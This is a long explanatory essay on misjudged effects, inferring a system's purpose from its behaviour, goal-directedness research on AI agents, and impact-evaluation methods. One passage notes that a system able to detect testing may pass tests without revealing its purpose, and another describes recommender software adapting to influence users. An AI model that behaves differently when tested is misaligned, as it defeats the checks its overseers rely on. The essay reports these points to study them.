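Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, believed that a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of crime. To test this, he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935, which became the first randomised experiment in criminology. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), psychologists paired boys from working-class areas of two Massachusetts cities who had similar health, temperament and family circumstances. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get help.

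Counsellors visited those boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop some pairs in 1942, leaving 253 pairs.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no significant effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 one, then traced the men in middle age and reported the results in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978). *Is Counselling Useful?* (Ring, 1995) reports that about two-thirds of the treated men thought the project had helped them. McCord's research assistant told Freakonomics Radio that some of them volunteered that they would have gone to prison if not for their counsellors.

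The criminal records did not support this belief. Ring reports that 72 of the treated group had a juvenile record, compared with 67 of the untreated group. For serious adult crime, the figures were 49 and 42, and for minor adult crime they were 119 and 126. With 253 men in each group, chance could easily produce any of these differences.

McCord's evidence of harm came mainly from other comparisons. The treated men were significantly more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder and to die before the age of 35. Among men with at least one conviction, the treated men were also more likely to have several. McCord had hoped to use computers to find benefits that the earlier follow-ups had missed, and the results surprised her so much that she repeated the analysis from the beginning.

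The harm is less certain than its fame suggests. McCord's 1978 analysis did not compare the men pair by pair, though a later one did. Welsh and colleagues cite a re-examination of the boys' original characteristics, which found small differences in favour of the untreated group on 19 of 20 variables. The untreated boys might therefore have ended up slightly better off even if the programme harmed no one. The comparison of repeat offenders also leaves out everyone who was never convicted. The coin toss balanced the two full groups, but it may not have balanced the offenders within them.

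*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up 72 years after the programme ended, found no significant differences between treated and untreated men in when or how they died. Eighteen treated and 14 untreated men had died before 40. The paper concludes that the earlier harm did not persist, but its figures do not rule harm out. The estimated death rate was 18% higher in the treated group, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher.

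Even allowing for these doubts, the programme did not measurably reduce crime, though most of the men who took part believed it had helped them. A man of 45 could remember what he was like as a boy, but he could not know how he would have turned out without a counsellor. He may still have been right that he gained something, since five years of visits from a kind adult can be good for a boy in ways that court records do not measure. But Cabot had not set out to test for that kind of benefit.

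People who ran social programmes were offended by McCord's findings and worried about their funding. Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* recounts that she received hostile telephone calls and that people shouted at her in public. Her son Geoffrey did act on the results, giving up volunteer mentoring even though he was enjoying it. He may have overcorrected, since the study tested one programme from the 1940s. McCord later suggested, as one explanation, that boys at the programme's summer camps had encouraged each other's bad behaviour. That explanation is uncertain because counsellors chose which boys went to camp.

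### Developers who thought they were faster

The Cambridge-Somerville men were looking back over three decades, but people can misjudge an effect just as badly when they have only recently finished the work.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Before the assignment, the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. At the end of the study, they estimated how much difference AI had made.

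| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, afterwards believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. They believed AI had made them faster, but the confidence interval for the measured slowdown, though wide at 2% to 39%, excluded any speedup.

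Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the hours the developers themselves reported for each task, so the developers had the raw figures and still misjudged the difference.

They came close to substituting the result they expected for the actual one. They had expected to save 24% but lost 19%, a shortfall of 43 percentage points. Yet they estimated that they had saved 20%, only 4 points less than expected. They noticed less than a tenth of the shortfall, so they judged their results less accurately than the city's managers did with a poor proxy.

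The slowdown is now a dated result, because most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which have long been superseded. The developers also had an average of five years' experience on their projects, so an assistant had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail in the same setting.

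METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), it reported that the new data did not reliably show how much AI was helping. Ten of the original developers took part again, and AI now cut their time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

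These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR (2026) therefore thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The widespread belief that AI helped had made its effect harder to measure, because few developers would work without it for the sake of a comparison.

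Evidence from companies supports the developers' view that AI tools speed up coding. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) estimated the effects of AI coding tools from the different dates at which 718 firms adopted them. Both assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity. The gains did not fully carry over to finished software, in the case of agents because people took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. A programmer who feels faster may now be right about the coding but still overestimate how much the firm benefits.

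People's estimates of how much AI helps them remain doubtful. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an elaborate data display when a simple chart would be enough.

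Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or had different work to do.

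### Donors and overhead

Donors to a charity seldom meet the people it helps, so they can rarely see for themselves how much those people benefit. Many judge the charity by its *overhead*, the share of its spending that goes on administration and fundraising. This is judging by effort, because overhead shows how much money reaches the work but not what the work achieves. One training charity might spend 5% on overhead and add one job for every £20,000, while another spends 30% and adds one for every £8,000. A donor who wants more people in work should choose the second.

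Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy tested donors' dislike of overhead in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* (2014). They sent appeals for an education project to 40,000 potential donors in the United States. Some letters only asked for money. The rest also mentioned a large private gift, described as a first contribution, a fund to match new donations, or a payment that covered all the overhead. The gift was the same size each time, but the letters in which it covered overhead raised the most, nearly three times as much as the plain appeal.

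It seems likely that the donors wanted their own money to go directly to the children. They were probably not using overhead as a sign of waste, since the project had the same costs whoever paid them. Their wish is understandable, but a donor can't use it to judge whether the project teaches anyone anything.

Experiments in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), by Lucius Caviola, Nadira Faulmüller and colleagues, suggest that such donors do care about effects. People gave a lot of weight to overhead when they saw one charity at a time, but gave more weight to how much good each charity did for the money when they saw two side by side. An overhead of 5% sounds low on its own, but few people know whether a given number of lives saved per thousand dollars is high. A city council might have the same trouble judging a report that its training course adds 3 points to employment.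 The figure would be much easier to judge if the report also mentioned a course that adds 9 points for the same money.

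## Whether a system's purpose can be read from its behaviour

Stafford Beer's dictum, "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), means roughly that we should work out a system's purpose by watching it, not by trusting statements of purpose. A council may decide to do this if it has trusted a training programme's stated purpose for ten years and then learns that the course helps nobody. The dictum has become a popular slogan, often used to mean that those in charge of a failing institution secretly want it to fail. Beer meant something milder. Whether either version holds depends on how much behaviour can show about aims.

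### Beer's spare parts

Beer set out the idea in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), a book on management cybernetics, which applies the study of control and feedback to organisations. In the central passage, quoted in Jose's *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...* (2022), Beer wrote that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

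One of Beer's examples was his own car. The manufacturer supplied spare parts by moving them from one repair shop to another, which took so long that the car developed new faults before the garage could fix the old one. Beer guessed that the company saw this as a way to minimise the money tied up in parts, but to him, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying them. He also concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, because he lived in west Wales, forty miles from a main-line station, and had to get there on a small diesel train that was full of noisy tourists and had no smoking carriage.

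Beer knew these conclusions were absurd. He used them to show that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer", so two people can impute different purposes to the same system and both be right about the facts. The slogan now tends to imply nearly the opposite, that a system has one true purpose hidden behind its official one.

Beer sounded more certain in *What is cybernetics?* (2002), the text of a speech he gave at the University of Valladolid in October 2001. He called the dictum that a system's purpose is what it does "bald fact", and a better starting point than assuming good intentions or passing moral judgement. But only what the system does is a fact. The repair shops did run short of parts, but it was an interpretation to say that they did so to save money or to annoy Beer.

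Cybernetics tied purpose to behaviour from the beginning. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener came to it through wartime work with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and a desired one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeless if an observer does not interpret it as directed to a goal. They admitted that a definition based on interpretation might seem too vague to use, but thought the distinction between purposeful and purposeless behaviour was indispensable.

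Feedback is a stricter test of purpose than Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. A stone rolling downhill does something, but it fails the feedback test because it does not change course to get around a wall. The city managers judged their course by its intended effect, so they corrected nothing. By this test, they were not running a system directed at employment, whatever they hoped.

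The American systems theorist Donella Meadows gave much the same advice as Beer. In a passage that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, she recommended watching a system for a while, because "purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals".

### The hospital and the buses

The programmer Nelson Elhage, on his blog nelhage, thinks people misunderstand each other when they argue about the dictum because it has two uses. Engineers use it as advice to study what a system does instead of what its makers believe it does. For example, they might check whether part of a program actually records the messages it receives or is only supposed to. Elhage considers this advice useful but close to a truism. Political commentators use the dictum to infer motive, reasoning that if a harm persists, the people in charge probably intend it, whatever they say. Elhage regards this as a rule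 of thumb that needs other evidence to support it.

The council can judge the course by its actual outcomes without inferring its purpose from them. It can find that the course adds no jobs and still not know whether anyone intended that result.

In a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued against the claim that the purpose of a system is what it does. The claim would imply that a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, that the New York bus system exists to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide (about 1.8 million tonnes), and that the Ukrainian military exists to get stuck in a stalemate with Russia. It would also imply that any army that loses a war exists to lose.

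The hospital falls short of its aim because cancer is hard to cure, while the buses achieve theirs but also pollute the air. Someone who calls both results purposes can no longer distinguish a system's purpose from its failures and side effects. Alexander imagines a government department dedicated to emitting as much carbon dioxide as possible, whose pipes people occasionally ride along on motorcycles. Like the bus system, the department produces both carbon dioxide and transport, but the two systems clearly exist for different reasons.

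His best argument is that a goal can explain most of what people do even if they usually fail to achieve it. He made it in replies to readers, also on Astral Codex Ten, when he took up Beer's remark about systems that consistently fail. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. An observer who assumes the agency is trying to keep them out will predict that it questions security staff and intercepts Israeli messages. An observer who rejects that assumption because the agency keeps failing has no more reason to expect these activities than unrelated ones.

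Alexander dates the phrase to 2001, more than twenty years too late, and his examples leave out the observer, who was central to Beer's account. But he mainly objected to how people use the phrase now. When he searched for it on X, he mostly found people praising it without giving an example. The examples he did find were almost always a system's worst result, presented as what the system was designed to do. An informal search of one website is weak evidence, but the results fit Elhage's impression that people often use the phrase to assign blame.

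### Incentives, rewards and survival

Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, defends the dictum for a narrower range of cases. He grants that it works badly for the hospital and the army, since even a perfectly designed hospital could not cure everyone. He argues that it works better when bad results come from an institution's own incentives. A civil service may describe itself as a force for rapid change, but if it rewards caution and slowness, those rewards cause the delays, and different incentives would produce different results.

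Reddy also distinguishes a system's purpose from a person's goal, which requires a mind. A bird's wings are for flying, although nobody designed them for it. An institution's founders, leaders and junior staff usually want different things, and nobody wants the average of them. He therefore infers a system's purpose from what it reliably produces and what would be different if it did not exist.

A system's effect is whatever would be different without it, so on this account the purpose of the training programme would be close to the result of an impact evaluation. Alexander answers that ordinary words are enough, since we can already say that the goal of the civil service is rapid change but that, because of perverse incentives, its effect is to prevent it. He is right that calling the slowness a "purpose" adds little except a hint that somebody wanted it. Reddy's version also has a practical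 difficulty. He recommends the dictum as a short cut because an institution's inner workings are hard to analyse. But people can use it safely only if they know whether a failure comes from incentives or from a hard problem, and finding that out requires the same analysis.

Another proposal is that a system's purpose is what it *rewards*. This avoids Alexander's counterexamples, because bus companies don't pay bonuses for emitting carbon dioxide and hospitals don't promote doctors for losing a third of their patients. Rewards are also easier to inspect than motives. An outsider who obtains a firm's promotion criteria can read them and press the managers to change them.

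Yet organisations often reward the wrong thing by mistake. Kerr's insurance company rewarded attendance, but attendance was not its purpose. An organisation may also reward a step towards its goal rather than the goal itself. A political party may judge its fundraisers by the money they raise, but want that money to help it win power so that it can change the law. Defenders of the proposal reply that an organisation has little right to claim a higher goal if it rewards only the intermediate step and checks nothing else. That is a fair criticism of how its managers pursue the goal, but it does not prove that they lack one.

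Another suggestion is that a system's purpose is whichever of its effects keep it going. Carrying passengers brings in the fares and public support that pay for next year's buses. The exhaust does not, so it counts as a side effect. The drivers' jobs might count as part of the purpose if the drivers lobby for the service. This view explains well why some failing systems persist. The invented city's programme survives because the council is pleased with a figure of 62% every year, and it would survive even if the course did nothing.

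However, an ingenious critic can find some way that almost any harm sustains the organisation that causes it. A common version of this argument holds that agencies prolong the problems they exist to solve in order to keep their budgets. Alexander suggests testing this on particular cases. Few people believe that abolishing a city's fire department would make fires rarer. Even a correct account of what sustains a system does not establish what anyone wants from it. The council may sincerely want its trainees to find work, although the programme survives because of the headline.

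### Any behaviour fits any goal

Each of these proposals infers a purpose from behaviour together with something else, such as incentives or a source of funds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never be enough. They studied software that learns what people want by watching them. Such software has only a person's actions from which to infer both what she wants and how competently she pursues it.

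Their argument starts with her *policy*, which is what she would do in every possible situation. They assume that the software already knows this perfectly. A *reward function*, R, represents her goal by scoring every action in every situation. A *planner*, p, turns a goal into a policy, and contains all her skill, habits and errors. An explanation of her behaviour is any planner and reward function that together produce it:

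p(R) = policy

For every policy and every goal R, there is a planner that produces that policy when given R. One example is a planner that produces the policy whatever goal it is given.

Suppose the cancer hospital cures 66% of its patients. The table gives four explanations for this rate and what each predicts if someone offers the hospital a cheap treatment that would raise it to 70%.

| Aim | How the hospital pursues it | Response to the cheap treatment |
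|---|---|---|
| Cure as many as possible | As well as current medicine allows | Adopts it |
| Cure exactly 66% | Perfectly | Refuses it |
| Cure as few as possible | Always chooses the option that is worst for its aim | Adopts it |
| None | Follows fixed routines | Depends on the routines |

Until someone makes the offer, all four fit the hospital's records equally well. The records would be the same whether the hospital tried to cure everyone and cured only two-thirds, or aimed to cure two-thirds and succeeded.

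Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe an explanation. One of the simplest explanations gives a person a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and assumes that she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It is simple because the program needs little more than a description of her behaviour. This is Beer's dictum taken literally. It always fits because it only restates what she did, so it cannot predict anything the observer did not already know.

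Reversing a goal barely lengthens the program either. If a planner and a goal explain some behaviour, so does the opposite goal combined with a planner that pursues the reverse of any goal it is given. A hospital with the goal of curing as few patients as possible could therefore behave exactly like an excellent one, if it planned in this reversed way.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language to make a favourite explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person, with realistic goals and biases, would be longer than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They support this by pointing out how intricate biases are (an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine) and how much people disagree about what is rational. Even if the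 conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation would not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

People still infer each other's aims constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. For example, nearly everybody assumes that hospital staff are trying to help patients, rather than trying to kill them and failing.

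### Offering the hospital a better treatment

An experiment can rule out a purpose, given the modest assumption that the hospital's managers can recognise an easy improvement and generally act on what they want. If they accept the new treatment, they were not aiming for a 66% cure rate. In his replies on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander is confident that they would accept it. He adds that if the cure rate were heading for 70% and an adviser proposed bringing it back down by driving a good doctor to drink, the hospital would fire the adviser.

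An offered improvement helps reveal a system's aim only if it is cheap and easy to understand. One reader argued that the hospital really is designed to cure 66% of patients, given its budget, doctors and approved drugs, since a hospital designed to cure 99% would look completely different. Alexander replied that administrators have already thought of having more money, but insurers and donors will not supply it. Administrators may therefore turn down an expensive improvement because they can't afford it, whatever their aim. Managers who turn down a complicated reform may only be confused.

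Leah Libresco Sargeant, another reader, suggested a similar test for side effects, based on the Catholic principle of double effect. This principle allows a doctor to deliver a baby too early for it to survive if an infection would otherwise kill the mother, provided, among other things, that the doctor does not intend the baby's death. Sargeant asks whether a system would readily switch to doing the good without the bad. She thinks that the cancer hospital would, but that the review system under America's National Environmental Policy Act would not.

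Something like this test has happened in practice. After researchers showed how to make the health-risk algorithm less biased, its manufacturer agreed to work on a new version, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted the bias. Volkswagen made excuses when regulators asked about its cars' emissions on the road. But the algorithm's manufacturer may have been protecting its reputation, and Volkswagen's cars had passed their laboratory tests. If a system can detect that it is being tested, passing may not reveal its purpose.

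Starting from a similar idea, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block water as well as a plug, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

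Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. A mouse that simply likes going right will not. The ice offers another check. If it made the mouse slip the wrong way three times out of four, a mouse that wanted cheese would aim away from it.

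An experimenter can also tell an end from a means by breaking the link between them and seeing which one the system still pursues. The city could announce that it will no longer use the placement rate to renew contracts. If the training firm went back to accepting people who had been out of work for years, it had pursued the rate to keep its contract. If it kept choosing applicants who were easy to place, its staff might have come to value the rate for itself.

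Kenton and colleagues used their method to question an earlier safety analysis of recommendation software. The analysis proposed training the software on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly build such models from records of past users. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the records would differ, and so would the model and the resulting recommendations. The software would therefore be adapting to the way it influences people, although nobody had set it that task.

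A thermostat is not an agent by this definition. Reddy treats it as obvious that a thermostat's purpose is to maintain the temperature of a room, because it responds to deviations, and this is consistent with Wiener's idea of feedback. But if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained on rewards. The training process adapts to changes in the environment, but the finished system generally does not, because training has stopped.

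### Whose purpose it is

Alexander found Sargeant's test interesting but saw a case where it fails. Suppose critics accuse a charity of existing to pay its chief executive a high salary. Applying the test means asking whether the charity would switch to helping the poor just as much while paying her nothing. The board, the junior staff and the donors would choose to switch, but she would not. If the charity's actions are a compromise among these people, there is no answer to what the charity itself would choose.

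An observer who defines a system too broadly can also attribute to it a purpose that nobody has. According to Alexander, some groups in San Francisco build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing anyone into them. Each group mostly does what it says it does, but the conflict prolongs homelessness. Someone who treats them all as one system will see a well-funded effort to preserve homelessness. Similarly, a housing bureau might lower home prices slightly while planning rules and investors raise them much more. Someone who looks only at the overall rise in prices would wrongly conclude that the bureau makes homes more expensive.

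The formal method has similar weaknesses. When a human and a robot share a goal, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Its results also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the true goal is missing from the model, the algorithm labels its direct causes as goals instead. An analyst who recorded the city's placement rate but not its contracts would conclude that the training firm wanted placements.

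An investigator can avoid some of these mistakes by asking about the people who make the decisions and using evidence other than behaviour. Alexander's example is the Biden administration's ban on selling advanced chips to China. The ban alone could reflect a wish to slow Chinese AI, a grudge against the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, or support for China's campaign against video-game addiction. Observers can be sure it was not about video games because they know what officials said and who lobbied them. A stated purpose is therefore some evidence of what a system's designers wanted, though poor evidence of the system's effect.

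### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal, a position close to Beer's view of the observer. They are writing about AI safety research, where people hope to detect goals that developers never intended. One proposed measure depends on how well an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is maximising some quantity. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so searching looks the same as wandering.

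They think technical changes could deal with problems of this sort. Deciding how specifically to describe the goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may or may not want cheese that it can eat only tomorrow. Every extra condition produces a new goal that fits the same behaviour. A second mouse makes the problem harder still, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

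Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside the system solves the problem, because systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 very simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights (its stored settings), but it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger models, where researchers usually examine activations, the values a network computes as it runs.

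Rajcic and Søgaard's argument shows that a measure of goal-directedness depends on which goals the observer thought to compare. But some comparisons still have clear answers. If a hospital adopts a cheap new treatment and cures more patients, that can rule out an aim of curing exactly 66% of them, even though no experiment may ever settle whether its managers want to cure patients or to be known for curing them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

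Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a full text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were less accurate in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

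The model was less reliable when the maze contained a useless key. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time. An observer applying the dictum might say that part of the model's purpose was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association.

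They also trained a program to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its activations. Only about 70% of the squares in the reconstructed maps were correct, but on average the maps placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. Many failures may therefore have come from a faulty picture of the maze and not from a lack of direction. Armstrong and Mindermann's software lacks this kind of evidence, which bears on competence separately from the goal.

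The 58% probably overstates how much the maps explain. In an open maze, two of the four moves are often correct, so some mistakes would fit even an unrelated map by chance. Across all moves, the model's choices fit the reconstructed maps less often (82.5%) than the real mazes (about 87%), perhaps because the researchers had to pick a single square from each blurred position. The model's choices did not change when the researchers altered one layer's activations at the points in the text from which they had read the maps. They affected its moves only by altering every layer at once, at other points in the text, and they consider the causal link unproven.

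Arghal and colleagues also knew the goal, because they had written it into the instructions. Finding a goal that nobody has specified would be much harder. The city council, however, can decide whether to keep paying for the course without knowing what its training firm wants. The firm may want good teaching, a renewed contract or a high placement rate, but the trainees' gain in employment is the same in each case, and the council can estimate it.

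## How impact evaluation finds the actual effect

To estimate how much the course helped the trainees, the council needs a comparison group that shows how they would have fared without it. Finding such a group is the hardest part of an impact evaluation. The council also has to decide what to measure, and what result would be good enough, before anyone sees the figures.

### Planning before the results are in

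For the invented city, an evaluation has six steps.

1. **State the effect in advance.** A place on the course costs £500, and the council is willing to pay £10,000 for each extra person in work. The course therefore has to raise employment by at least 5 percentage points.
2. **Choose outcomes that matter to the people affected.** The evaluator keeps the six-month check, so that the mayor can compare the result with his 62%, but counts only jobs of at least 16 hours a week. She also follows everyone's earnings for two years, because trainees want work that lasts.
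3. **Include likely harms.** The course could delay some people's job search, so she records how long each person stays out of work.
4. **Build a counterfactual.** The course has 1,000 places and 2,000 suitable applicants. The city draws lots.
5. **Estimate.** She compares everyone who won a place with everyone who did not, and calculates how far chance could have moved the result.
6. **Decide.** The council applies the 5-point rule that it set at the start.

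Researchers often *preregister* a study: before they have the results, they publish which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them. Without preregistration, an evaluator who looks at twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless course can expect one to look significant by chance, and she may sincerely come to believe that it was the one that mattered.

### Why drawing lots works

Each applicant has two possible outcomes. Write Y(1) for her outcome if the city offers her a place and Y(0) for her outcome if it doesn't, with 1 for being in work and 0 for being out of work. The average effect of the offer is

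E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E means the average over all the applicants. The evaluator has to get the two averages from different people.

Suppose the city had skipped the lottery and compared its trainees with unemployed people who never applied. It might find that 62% of the trainees had work and only 50% of the others. But people who apply for a course tend to be keener to work, and perhaps 60% of them would have found a job anyway. The comparison then mixes two quantities:

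difference between the groups = effect of the course + difference that would have existed anyway

12 points = 2 points + 10 points

The city would see only the 12. The second quantity is *selection bias*, and adjusting for age or schooling removes only the part of it that those facts explain. The city can't adjust directly for how determined people are, because no form records it.

A lottery removes selection bias because a draw pays no attention to determination or anything else. On average over all the ways the draw could have gone, the winners and losers would have done equally well without the course:

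E[Y(0) | won a place] = E[Y(0) | did not]

The same holds for Y(1), so the difference between the groups' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Any single random assignment can still put a few extra determined people in one group, but statisticians can calculate how large such chance imbalances tend to be.

The evaluator can bring back selection bias by dropping people after the lottery. If she leaves out winners who never turned up, for example, she compares the more committed winners with all of the losers. She should therefore keep everyone in the group the lottery put them in, which researchers call an *intention-to-treat* analysis. If 80% of the winners attend and the offer does nothing for the rest, she can divide the result by 0.8 to get the effect on those who attended.

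The lottery also assumes that one person's place doesn't affect another person's outcome. That is doubtful for jobs, because a trainee may take a vacancy that someone who lost the lottery would have filled. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested this in France by randomly varying the share of young jobseekers in each area who were offered help finding work. Those offered help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but the gains faded, and part of them seemed to come at the expense of jobseekers who had no help. Comparing lottery winners with losers in a single city would count such a transfer twice, once as a job the winners gained and once as a job the losers didn't get.

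### Two points, give or take four

Six months after the lottery, 62% of the 1,000 people with a place have work, compared with 60% of the 1,000 without one, so the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. The group without a place received no training, yet it was only one job short of the success rate that would have renewed the training firm's contract.

The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one draw to another:

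√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2.3 points to +6.3. The course may do slight harm, have no effect, or do rather more good than the council asked for. An extra job costs £25,000 if the effect is 2 points, and about £8,000, which is within the council's limit, if it is 6.3 points.

It would be wrong to report that the course "had no effect". If its true effect were 2 points, a trial of this size would have only about a 15% chance of producing a statistically significant result. This chance is the trial's *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people they need in each group is

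(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300

The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,500 people in each group, so the trial was too small even for the effect the council had said it wanted.

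Small trials can also exaggerate an effect. With 1,000 people in each group, an estimate has to exceed about 4.3 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points, any city that gets a significant positive result will report more than twice that. This is the winner's curse again, and it is one reason courses that do well in a pilot often do worse when other cities adopt them.

### Comparing changes when there was no lottery

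Often the city has already given everyone a place before anybody thinks of evaluating the course. The evaluator may then use *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of jobseekers who found work within six months rose from 52% to 62% in the city after the course began, and from 50% to 58% in a neighbouring town without one.

effect = (62 − 52) − (58 − 50) = 2 points

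The method assumes that without the course, the city's rate would have risen by the same 8 points as the town's, which economists call the assumption of *parallel trends*. The town and the city can still differ, since a lasting difference between them cancels out. An evaluator can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but a factory that opened in the city in the same month as the course could still have raised the city's rate.

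Training programmes often break the assumption. In the 1970s the economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that trainees' earnings tend to fall just before they enrol, because losing a job leads people to seek training. Some trainees' earnings would have recovered without the course, so evaluators who compare trainees' rise in earnings with that of people in steady work will mistake this recovery for an effect of the course.

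Robert LaLonde (1986) tested how much this kind of problem matters in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. He took data from a randomised evaluation of an American job-training programme, replaced the control group with people from national surveys, and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. The estimated effects varied widely by method, and many were far from the experimental result. Methods have improved since, but an analyst without an experiment still cannot be sure which estimate to believe.

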